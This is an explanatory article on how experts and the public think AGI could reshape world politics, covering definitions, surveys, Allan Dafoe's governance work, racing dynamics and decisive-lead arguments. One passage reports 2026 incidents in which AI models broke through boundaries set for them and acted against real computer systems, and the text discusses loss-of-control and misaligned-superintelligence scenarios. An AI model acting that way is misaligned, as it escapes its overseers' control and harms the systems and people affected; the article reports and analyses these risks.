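# What experts and the public think about AGI transforming world politics

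## What does it mean to say that AGI could transform world politics?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Strategists, security officials, AI researchers and voters disagree about whether and how such systems would change relations between countries. One country might become far more powerful than the rest. A race to build AGI might lead to war. Companies might come to rival governments, or people might lose control of the systems altogether.

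Governments have started planning for AGI before the debate about it is settled. In December 2025, the U.S. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee of its senior leaders in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the yearly defence act. The committee must prepare policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", study how adversaries might pursue AGI, and report by January 31, 2027. The law defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. Senator Mike Rounds's July 2025 proposal for a similar committee, *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), defined AGI as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks".

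### AGI, superintelligence and the frontier

AGI began in the 1990s as a rallying term for a small group of researchers. It was a lean decade for the field, and scientists who talked about building thinking machines could be dismissed as cranks. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser points out that "general" describes the breadth of a system's abilities, which is independent of how good it is at any one thing. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots, were general but barely articulate. By some older definitions, then, AGI arrived years ago, but many people now use the term for something closer to superintelligence.

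Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would be far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, an American think tank), that many leaders of the top AI companies think it could come within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power. Segal adds that other researchers are more sceptical. The distinction matters for politics because a country with AGI would have something like an enormous supply of competent workers, while a country with superintelligence might have plans and weapons that no rival could understand.

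Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, so some systems always qualify, whereas AGI is a level of capability that someone may or may not reach. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, sets no fixed threshold for model size or computing power, and allows for the boundary to move when people give systems new tools and permissions.

Whether an AI system counts as AGI depends a good deal on the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as valuable work shifts with wages, regulation and labour markets. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, draws on psychology instead. It requires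 an AI to match a well-educated adult across the abilities that human cognitive tests cover, and scores it from 0 to 100 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies this standard to models from 2024 and 2025 and concludes that they fail. They were brilliant in places, but the standard requires parity in every ability and they had serious gaps, notably in long-term memory. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects any definition based on human ability, arguing that human cognition is not very general either.

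As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems can do research mathematics, write software and operate computers, though unevenly. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Within days of releasing Astra, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

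AGI Society noted that neither man named a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that an eight-year-old could surely still do trivial things that Astra fails at. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Surveys have the same problems of definition. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, polls strategists and forecasters every year about the decade ahead. The latest round, reported in *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), defined AGI as AI "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". Taken literally, that definition excludes a system that falls short of humans on even one task. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American practitioners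 for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), asked about "AGI-like" systems, meaning future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". It treated autonomy, the degree to which a system acts on its own, as something that could vary separately. This leaves a lot open, because a system that knows everything but acts only on request poses a different problem from one that pursues its own plans for weeks.

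In the questionnaire for CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, researchers avoided the term "AGI". They asked about "frontier AI capabilities" in 2035 and told respondents to think of "a moving target, not today's benchmark". Somebody who expects superintelligence by 2030 and somebody who expects slightly better chatbots can therefore choose the same answer while imagining very different futures. So percentages from CFR and the Atlantic Council don't measure the same thing, even when both come from foreign-policy people and concern the mid-2030s.

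Some of IST's respondents thought the whole subject was too vague to ask about, and one wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Participants in an expert meeting that the Federation of American Scientists described in *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) dealt with this vagueness in a reasonable way. They accepted that the concept is contested, but broadly agreed that the dangers to security and stability grow as systems become more capable and autonomous, whether or not anyone can say exactly when AGI arrives.

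### A little vocabulary from international politics

The balance of power is how military, economic and technological strength is divided among states. The division can be uneven, despite the word "balance".

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind and everyone ends up worse off. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to make this distinction difficult, because a data centre used to design medicines looks much the same from a satellite as one used to design cyberattacks.

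Jervis also argued that many conflicts come less from real clashes of interest than from how leaders perceive their rivals and the effects of their own actions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues built their survey on this idea, and it is the best reason to study opinion about AGI. A president who believes that AGI will win wars can shift budgets and move armies because of that belief, even if it is wrong.

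A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, changes many sectors and has most of its effect through wide adoption. If AGI resembles electricity, the gains go to whoever uses it throughout an economy, and inventing it first may matter little. Segal describes this as the hope of the middle powers, including India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. People who expect the first country to build AGI to dominate usually compare it to the atomic bomb instead.

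Strategic stability, in the narrow sense that comes from nuclear strategy, means that no major power sees a gain in striking first, even in a crisis. Others use the word more loosely. CFR told its respondents that stability meant "the likelihood of great power conflict, crisis, and systemic disruption" and had nothing to do with preserving any existing order. By that definition, a world in which China peacefully overtakes the United States is stable, though many people in Washington would not call it that.

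### Four claims that people run together

"AGI will transform world politics" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The most familiar meaning is that AGI would shift the balance of power between states, and that this could happen without a war. Unequal access to computing power could drive the shift. By Segal's figures, as of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in clusters of the chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 percent. Segal argues that if advanced models can help build better ones, the gap between leaders and followers could widen until the middle powers can never close it.

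A separate claim is that AGI makes war between great powers more likely. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, from the American research organisation RAND, counts the race to build AGI as one of the five problems, because a scramble for superiority might trigger the conflict that superiority is supposed to deter. If Beijing concluded that an American company was months from AGI, and that whoever got there first would dictate terms to everyone else, it might see an attack on the company's data centres as its last chance. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) notes that existing proposals include "military preemption to ensure no one can build such a capability". The belief that AGI is close would be enough to start the war in this example, even if AGI were decades away or impossible.

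AI could also lead to war without AGI. CFR asked its experts to rank several sources of escalation, including the misreading of AI-generated signals during a crisis, which could happen with fairly ordinary software. An expert who says that AI raises the risk of war may therefore not be talking about AGI.

Another claim is that power moves from states to companies. Segal reports that American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, compared with the roughly $3.3 billion that the US government put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the French company Mistral joined the Group of Seven leaders at their June 2026 meeting in the French Alps, according to Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, the published results of the CFR survey. The sharpest example is the dispute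 in late 2025 and early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were still using Claude to support operations in Iran.

That episode shows both the power of AI companies and its limits. It is remarkable that a company tried to set terms for the world's most powerful military, but the military punished it, as states do. Segal treats the question of who governs AI in the United States as open, but has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China. The specialists whom CFR surveyed named regulatory capture among their top concerns. This is a less overt form of corporate power, in which AI labs gain power over the governments that should be overseeing them.

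Finally, AGI might escape everyone's control. RAND raises the possibility of a system autonomous enough to count as an independent actor in world politics. The closest real events came to light in July and August 2026. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, AI models broke through the boundaries people had set for them and acted against real computer systems in several separate incidents. Some of these happened during safety or security tests. People noticed and reported the incidents, so they fall well short of the full scenario, in which humans lose control and have no clear way to regain it. Humans could also lose control slowly. Some of IST's respondents worried less about a breakout than about officials handing over one task after another until nobody remembers how to do the work without AI.

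The four can reinforce each other. A security dilemma gives two states a reason to hurry, which makes accidents more likely. One can also make another less relevant, since there is little point in asking which country gained from AGI if nobody controls it. Surveys do not always cover all four. CFR's questionnaire has separate items on the balance among states, the leverage of companies and other non-state actors, and great-power conflict, but none specifically on AI escaping human control. The closest it comes is an answer option about autonomous weapons. IST's team asked about loss of control directly.

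### Will it come, what would it do, what should anyone do?

Respondents to a survey about AGI may be answering any of these questions, and it is easy to mistake one for another. In the Atlantic Council's survey, Aylward and colleagues found that 58 percent expected AGI by 2036 and 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs over the decade. The second question was about AI in general, so those who answered positively were not necessarily welcoming AGI. Readers also cannot tell from the two totals how many respondents gave both answers.

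Answers are also harder to interpret when the question includes a date. CFR asked whether AI would give non-state actors more leverage relative to states by 2035. One expert might answer "less" because they doubt AI will matter much by then. Another might give the same answer while expecting AGI in 2029, because they think governments would quickly take over the companies that built it. To tell these views apart, a researcher would have to ask what would happen if AGI arrived, and ask separately about its arrival.

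Policy preferences are also distinct from beliefs about AGI's effects. IST's team asked which uses of AI should be off limits, such as letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, and a respondent can support that ban without having an opinion about AGI. People who agree about AGI's effects can still disagree about policy. CNAS describes a debate that ranges from a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI, modelled on the American programme that produced the atomic bomb, to the use of force to stop anyone from building it. The people at the two ends may have nearly identical beliefs about how much power AGI would confer.

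### Where the evidence comes from

In an expert survey, people with relevant knowledge answer the same questions. Their answers can show where specialists agree and disagree, but the respondents are rarely a random sample of any profession. Brandt and Segal recruited by email among CFR's members and partner institutes, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, so their percentages describe only the people who answered.

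Public polls aim to represent a whole population. In a probability sample, every member of that population has a known chance of being asked. In an opt-in panel, the pollster recruits volunteers and weights their answers so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Brandt and Segal cite a typical result from March 2026, when 74 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. That result concerns domestic regulation, so it is weak evidence of what Americans think about treaties or China.

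A survey experiment tests what causes opinions to change. The researcher randomly assigns respondents to read different texts. For instance, half might read that a rival country is ahead in AI while the other half does not, and then both groups say whether they would accept slower development. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups beyond ordinary sampling noise comes from the text. The result shows how a piece of information affects opinion on the day, which may differ considerably from how people would react in a real crisis, under pressure from politicians and newspapers.

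Written arguments give reasons, which poll percentages leave out. For *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), RAND and Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, commissioned specialists in AI, international relations and national security to examine how a race to build AGI might make the world less stable. Readers can follow such a paper step by step and find the assumption its conclusion depends on, but only a survey can measure how many other people share that assumption.

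## How did Allan Dafoe frame the question?

Allan Dafoe laid out many of the arguments in this debate in 2018, when few scholars of world politics were writing about AI. Before 2016, according to the Oxford Martin School's short biography, *Allan Dafoe*, he was a professor at Yale who worked on peace between great powers and studied reputation and honour as motives for war. At Oxford he became the first director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that later left the university to become a non-profit. He also co-wrote early surveys of AI researchers and of the American public. Today he leads work on frontier AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose rivalry he used to study.

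### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) is a research agenda of about fifty pages, much of it written as questions. He defines the AI governance problem as the search for worldwide rules and institutions that give advanced AI the best chance of doing good. "Advanced AI" means systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2018, whether or not they are general. His other main term, "transformative AI", means advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. A program that could only locate submarines would qualify if it upset nuclear deterrence. These definitions let him avoid debating what counts as AGI, but they make his subject very broad.

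Dafoe asks readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading AI lab concludes that a big push would bring superhuman abilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. These might include lie detection, cyber operations, persuasion or AI research itself. Nobody can tell which will come first or what effects they will have together. Governing AI means preparing for that moment, so that somebody knows what to advise the lab and its government, and so that firms and countries don't race each other for short-sighted advantage. This was a thought experiment in 2018, but by 2026 *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues) could call human-level AGI a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations.

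Dafoe divides the research into three clusters and explains them by analogy with building a city. The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel. It covers what AI could do, how hard it is to make safe, and how suddenly new abilities might appear. A better algorithm, for example, could produce them very suddenly by unlocking computing power already installed for other purposes. AI politics corresponds to the developers, residents and businesses who want different things from the city. This cluster covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security, and Dafoe expects security to dominate once AI offers a strategic military benefit. Ideal governance corresponds to the master plan, which is what people would choose to build if they could cooperate. He admits that this cluster was the least developed. In slides from a 2019 talk, published by the Future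 of Life Institute (2019), he added a fourth area for turning long-term goals into near-term policy.

Dafoe then names four sources of catastrophic risk, the first of which is robust totalitarianism. Dictators have needed officers and soldiers willing to repress people. Autonomous weapons could remove that check, while mass surveillance and lie detection would expose opponents early. The second source is great-power war. A government might attack while it still could if AI gave a large advantage to whoever struck first, or was expected to make a rival much stronger. A crisis might also escalate faster than humans could manage and lead to a war that nobody chose.

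One of the remaining two risks is that developers build broadly superhuman AI whose goals don't match human values, which could lead to human extinction. Dafoe thinks a race makes this much more likely, since safety measures plausibly take time and money that a racing lab won't want to spend. The other is that competition could slowly erode what people care about, even if humanity avoids all the other dangers. He has in mind a world in which every actor repeatedly faces a steep trade-off between pursuing its own values and staying competitive, and the actors that choose their values fall behind.

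Dafoe treats all four risks as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, so the remedy is institutions that make the responsible parties bear the cost. He calls the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with these risks, and says that without them it may take a "technical miracle" to come through safely. Dafoe is a political scientist, and many AI researchers would put more weight on the engineering. He attaches no probabilities to the four risks. He explains in the preface that he focuses on extreme dangers because his readers prioritise extreme stakes, and that they shouldn't infer that such dangers are likely.

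Dafoe listed six conditions that make international agreements easier, and judged that AI did poorly on four of them because compliance was hard to define and verify, being cheated was risky, and cheating was tempting. He was more hopeful about the other two, since governments might come to see a shared danger, and China and the West had "a relatively cooperative relationship" compared with the rivals in other arms races. This part of the agenda has become dated. His later overview of the field describes the two sides moving apart, with Washington blocking exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China and Beijing effectively banning most Western AI services.

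### Superintelligence or electricity?

Dafoe's second major statement of the problem, the Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI governance* (2020), contrasts several pictures of what advanced AI will be like. In one of these, the superintelligence picture, the danger is a single AI agent vastly more capable than any human, which might emerge quickly by improving itself. If that is right, a few decisions at a few labs will determine nearly everything, and the best response is to make those labs careful and competent.

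In the general-purpose-technology picture, fairly mundane systems spread through factories, armies and police forces, much as electricity did, and change how countries get rich and how wars start. AGI may not arrive on any particular day. Dafoe argues that the danger can be just as great, but that it is spread over many more scenarios and that existing governments and institutions matter far more. In a third picture, between the other two, an ecology of AI systems collectively exceeds human abilities without any one system dominating the rest.

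Dafoe recommends a broad portfolio of research because nobody knows which picture is right. He points out that even someone whose main fear is superintelligence should want to understand the world in which it would appear. This is sensible, but it makes his position hard to refute, because a critic who shows that a sudden takeover is implausible has addressed only one of the pictures.

Dafoe's overview chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, also titled *AI Governance*, gives more weight to the broader picture. It keeps the four risks, but the first now begins with inequality and social turbulence, followed by totalitarianism. Dafoe looks at AI through three lenses, each narrower than the one before.

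As a general-purpose technology, AI should make economies grow and also displace people, firms and countries. Those who expect to lose will resist, and the expected rise and fall of countries can lead to war. General-purpose technologies also have both peaceful and military uses, which makes arms control difficult. As an information technology, AI is expensive to create and cheap to copy, so a few firms tend to capture the market. It also lets commanders carry out orders without officers who might object to shooting civilians. And it can speed up crises, as automated trading has done in stock-market crashes that lasted minutes.

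Dafoe considers the last lens, AI as a technology of intelligence, the least developed and the most revealing. He compares AI to the price system, government bureaucracies, and the general staffs that plan wars, which all solve problems no individual could solve and are all hard to control. Companies deceive their shareholders, as Enron did with its accounts, and armies overthrow governments. Dafoe offers this comparison to readers who find runaway AI far-fetched. Societies have never fully learned how to keep powerful agents loyal, and AI may be the hardest case yet, because it could be so much cleverer than its supervisor that the supervisor wouldn't know what to ask. I find the analogy more persuasive as a warning than as reassurance, since generals who plot coups at least depend on soldiers who can refuse.

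### Structural risk

Most discussions of AI risk sort the dangers into misuse, where someone does harm on purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), argued that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. Technology also changes the situation in which people make decisions, and it can push well-meaning, competent people towards disaster while working as designed. They called this structural risk. As a rough test, a danger is structural if replacing one reckless person with a wiser one would leave it about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

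Their main example is nuclear deterrence. Suppose two rivals each keep missiles on submarines and mobile launchers that the other cannot find. Neither can hope to win by striking first, because enough missiles would survive to retaliate. Then one of them develops AI that can track most of the other's missiles using satellite images and sensor data. Even if it has no intention of attacking, its rival can no longer count on being able to retaliate, and in a serious crisis the rival has a reason to fire before it loses the ability to do so. The first country can work this out too, which gives it a reason to move even earlier. The resulting war might not involve any AI-controlled weapons, and the missiles would still be trackable if either side had a calmer president. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that the plausibility of this scenario "remains to be seen".

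Structure also shapes how people build AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

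One can object that this was simply negligence, since particular engineers made a bad decision. Most real failures mix bad intentions, incompetence and bad incentives, and it is rarely clear which of them predominates. The concept is more useful as a prompt to look for incentives than as a way to classify disasters. In the paper's historical example, tightly interlocking railway timetables may have pushed governments into all-or-nothing mobilisation in 1914, but historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered.

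### Why competition could leave everyone worse off

Structural problems are especially hard to fix between countries, because no authority can make and enforce rules for the great powers. International relations scholars call this condition anarchy. In the overview chapter, Dafoe combines it with the prospect of large gains from being ahead in AI. Each government might prefer that everyone proceed carefully, but a government that is careful alone may lose. So each gives up some safety for speed, and they all face a danger they didn't want.

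Simple formal models of racing suggest that rational leaders would accept a substantial risk of catastrophe but stop short of making it certain. Dafoe gives several reasons why real leaders might do worse. They would be in such a race for the first time, facing risks outside anyone's experience. They may be overconfident, or may care about winning for its own sake, and a leader who thinks that national honour or the survival of the regime is at stake will risk far more to avoid backing down. His earlier research on honour and war is relevant to this last point.

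Leaders may also be unable to see how careful the other side is being or, worse, may disagree about what counts as careful. If AI safety depends heavily on contested theories, each side can sincerely believe that its own programme is safe and its rival's is reckless, and respond by taking more risks. This seems to be the most AI-specific of Dafoe's reasons, because two governments that count each other's missiles can at least agree on the number.

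The chapter also compares AI with nuclear weapons and suggests that AI is mostly harder to control. AI is more valuable to civilians, more widely spread around the world, and harder to separate into safe and dangerous uses. Inspectors can look for centrifuges and reactor fuel, but the most tangible part of a military AI programme is computer hardware that ordinary businesses also use. Once a country has a secure nuclear deterrent, extra warheads add little, so the pressure to keep up eases. Each advance in AI may continue to matter, which would give rivals a reason to keep racing indefinitely.

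Dafoe's preferred solution is some combination of norms, treaties and impartial international bodies that set safety standards and check compliance. He concedes that the inspections needed to reassure a rival can also expose military secrets, and that a global authority strong enough to end great-power competition could become a tyranny. He leaves open whether such an authority would be worth the risk.

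An obvious objection to his argument about the slow erosion of values is that countries have competed for centuries, yet people have become much richer and freer over the last two. Dafoe replies that technology and human interests may simply have happened to align in that period. Industrial machinery needed workers, and knowledge economies needed educated, free ones, so countries that treated their people well grew stronger. The invention of farming, by contrast, did not obviously improve people's lives. If AI replaces human labour more than it complements it, and governments no longer need their citizens' support, the same competition could start to reward neglecting them. This explains how the trend could reverse, but it doesn't establish that AI will replace more labour than it complements, which economists still dispute.

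The chapter ends with a much stronger claim, that powerful technology and great-power competition are "ultimately not compatible" with humanity's long-run flourishing. Dafoe admits that confident predictions of nuclear apocalypse were wrong. He suggests that the people who made them may still have understood the strategic logic, much as some analysts in the late 1920s foresaw the logic of nuclear war but expected the threat to be bombers carrying poison gas. That may be so, but decades of nuclear rivalry without nuclear war are some evidence that states can live with dangerous competition for a long time. And because "ultimately" sets no time limit, no amount of further peace could refute the claim.

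### Is AI that special?

Some critics think Dafoe exaggerates how different AI is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe it as a "normal technology". In Genewein and colleagues' account of this possibility, AGI might have profound effects, but they would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt without great disruption. Plans for emergency treaties would then seem excessive.

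Dafoe answered an early version of this objection in a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He thought that mass unemployment, near-universal surveillance and the exposure of nuclear submarines were possible even if AI research had stopped that year and people only added more data, sensors and computing power. He also argued that something more dramatic deserves some research and policy effort if one cannot confidently rule it out. He had made a similar point in a January 2018 talk at Stanford, *Governing the AI Revolution*, where he listed volatile shifts in national power among the challenges from "existing and soon-to-exist capabilities".

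The two sides agree more than they seem to, because Dafoe's own general-purpose lens is built on comparing AI to electricity. They disagree about the size and speed of the change. Dafoe expects AI to transform politics faster than most earlier technologies did, but his chapter offers little evidence for this beyond the plausible pace of technical progress. That progress has since been very fast, which supports his view on this point. But political change also depends on adoption, and a ministry or an army can take years to reorganise around a tool that already works.

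Dafoe's most recent statement, *From AGI to ASI*, leaves room for the "normal technology" outcome, which the critics might not expect. Genewein, Dafoe and their twelve coauthors doubt that AGI will arrive in one great step. They think a series of transformative changes across many areas of science and technology may be a better picture.

They also calculate that if the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year, a job that costs a billion dollars today will cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. Today's frontier abilities would become a cheap commodity even if the most advanced systems stopped improving, a prospect they call "cognitive industrialization". They make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders both want the strongest systems available. If they are right, a country's lead in AI might soon matter less in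 the civilian economy but still matter a great deal in a conflict. Because there are so many authors, not every claim is necessarily Dafoe's personal forecast.

### Present harms and the language of races

Another complaint, common among scholars of AI ethics, is that talk of extinction and superintelligence distracts from the people AI is hurting now. Dafoe calls this framing unhelpful and often misplaced, because work on present and future problems overlaps a good deal. He recommends "scalable governance", meaning solutions to current problems that will remain useful when the stakes are extreme. The chapter also discusses present harms at some length, including software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists found that its errors tended to hurt black defendants and help white ones.

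The reply is convincing for surveillance and autonomous weapons, since the same rules could protect dissidents today and prevent a far worse dictatorship later. It is weaker for other problems. A method for verifying an AI treaty doesn't help a defendant whom a court has wrongly labelled dangerous, and a researcher who spends a year on one problem can't spend it on the other. The 2018 agenda openly put extreme risks first, so the ethicists were right that priorities differed.

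Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talking about an AI arms race could help start one. Dafoe cited them in his agenda and largely agrees. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he explained that a race needs only the perception that the other side is racing. Even a government that thinks AI is strategically worthless has to worry about a rival that believes the opposite. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. News organisations treated it almost as doctrine, but Putin had said it off the cuff while commenting on students' science projects, and had added that Russia would share its AI with the world.

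In the later chapter, Dafoe says the word "arms" is mostly wrong, since governments are competing over supply chains, industry and prestige more than weapons. He suggests "strategic technology competition" instead, but he also offers "the AI race" as an alternative, uses it as a heading, and writes of possible "AI Manhattan Projects". He probably couldn't avoid such language entirely. Anyone who wants governments to stay out of a race has to describe it, and some readers will take the description as advice to compete harder.

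### From a dozen researchers to a crowded field

In 2018, Dafoe complained that "scholarly attention to the AI revolution remains negligible". The group he directed at Oxford had about a dozen people at the time. A year later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that social scientists other than some economists had been slow to take an interest in AI, even though many of them spend their careers studying how terrible outcomes arise without anyone intending them.

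That complaint no longer holds for AI in general. In June 2024, Baele, Bukhari and colleagues described research on AI and international relations as "thriving yet still fragmented" in *AI IR*, a forum in the journal *International Studies Review*. The *RUSI Journal*, from a British defence think tank, ran a special section asking five experts whether existing theories of international relations can explain AI's effects on geopolitics, which De Angelis introduced in *An Introduction*. In May 2026, the American Political Science Association's presidential task force on AI posted the *Introduction* to its report, with sections on national security and international relations as well as on democracy and jobs.

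Interest in AI has not brought agreement about it. *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* (2026), a Stanford page on the state of the subject that summer, describes attitudes ranging "from utopian to dystopian", with many people also considering the technology overhyped. AI is only one of many concerns for scholars of world politics. When the journal *International Organization* asked for short essays on the future of world order, it received 208 submissions in about six weeks and published fifteen. *The Future of Global Governance and World Order* (2025), by Leeds, Mosley and colleagues, introduces essays on refugees, peacekeeping, the dollar and climate change. In the essay that deals most directly with governing AI, Weymouth expects large technology firms to ally with particular governments and to push for restrictions, whereas earlier multinationals pushed for open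 markets. This prediction is not about superintelligence, but it fits Dafoe's 2018 question about whether countries would start backing national AI champions.

Research on AGI and world politics has grown too, much of it in think tanks, university institutes and the AI companies themselves. RAND now has a standing initiative on the subject, which Mitre and Predd presented in *The Geopolitics of AGI* (2026). Negele, Juijn and colleagues call for a European preparedness plan in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (2025). Google DeepMind, Dafoe's employer, publishes essays on the implications of AGI through its DeepMind Institute. These are useful, but the company has a stake in the subject. Perhaps the clearest sign of change is the collection on the AGI race from RAND and Perry World House. Its contributors include James Fearon, known for his work on why states go to war when a bargain would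 serve them better, and Jane Vaynman, who studies arms control. Dafoe relied on both in his overview chapter to explain why rivals struggle to restrain each other.

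## Would AGI give one country decisive power over the others?

The first country to build AGI could dominate the rest only if its lead lasted and it could turn that lead into wealth or military strength. Some strategists think both would happen almost automatically. Others expect rivals to catch up, or expect power to go to whichever country uses AI most widely. Some also doubt that even a brilliant AI would enable a country to easily defeat a well-armed opponent.

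### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case that AGI would give one country a decisive lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, labs can run huge numbers of them day and night, which accelerates progress. According to an unofficial digest, *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI roughly a year later.

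The first country to build superintelligence would in effect have billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human. Aschenbrenner expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A rival only a year or two behind in AI would be decades behind in weapons. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be decisive.

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had sensors, stealth aircraft and guided weapons that put it 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner doubts that nuclear weapons would save the weaker side in a future war. Better sensors could find its submarines,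 tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a lead of 20 or 30 years in weapons can be decisive, but not that a two-year lead in AI would produce such a lead in weapons. Engineers have to build, test and mass-produce a new weapon, and some of that takes time however clever the designers are. Aschenbrenner concedes that frictions could slow the process, but he expects robots to speed up manufacturing too. His argument therefore depends on rapid progress in robotics as well as in AI research.

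Espionage is a bigger problem for the argument. Aschenbrenner thought American labs were so insecure that China could easily steal their algorithms, or even a finished AGI, which is why he wants the labs locked down. An American lead might otherwise end as soon as China copied the files. *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026, recommends that Washington prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. That advice makes little sense unless the country in second place still has time to recover.

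Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in AI. According to a course page from Aalborg University, he founded an AI investment fund after OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and it manages over $1.5 billion. His forecasting record is mixed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the essay more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where Aschenbrenner expected a security clampdown but there have been commercial deals and looser export controls instead.

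### How long would a head start last?

Some versions of the argument don't depend on a sudden breakthrough. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage could emerge from gradual progress, and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that one country could come to dominate simply by growing faster. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical model of two rival economies. The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in AI quality, AI adoption, and computer hardware.

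Suppose one country has a six-month lead in AI technology, measured in months of progress at today's pace. Rivals copy what they can, and the lead after t years is 6 × e^(λt) months. A negative λ (lambda) means that rivals are catching up, and a positive one means that the lead helps the country pull further ahead. The values of λ below come from Sytsma's report, but the six-month example is an illustration and leaves out the rest of the model.

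| Assumption | λ per year | What happens to a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Fast catching up | −0.25 | Halves every 2.8 years and falls below one month after about 7 years |
| Medium catching up | −0.15 | Halves every 4.6 years and falls below one month after about 12 years |
| Slow catching up | −0.10 | Halves every 6.9 years and falls below one month after about 18 years |
| Weak self-reinforcement | +0.10 | Doubles every 6.9 years |
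| Strong self-reinforcement | +0.50 | Doubles every 1.4 years and reaches four years after about 4 years |

Even the "fast" catch-up rate may be too slow for AI. Sytsma based the catch-up rates partly on how quickly ordinary corporate research loses its value, with a central estimate of 15 percent a year. AI companies have moved faster than that. Google looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but by Aschenbrenner's own account it was competing seriously a year and a half later.

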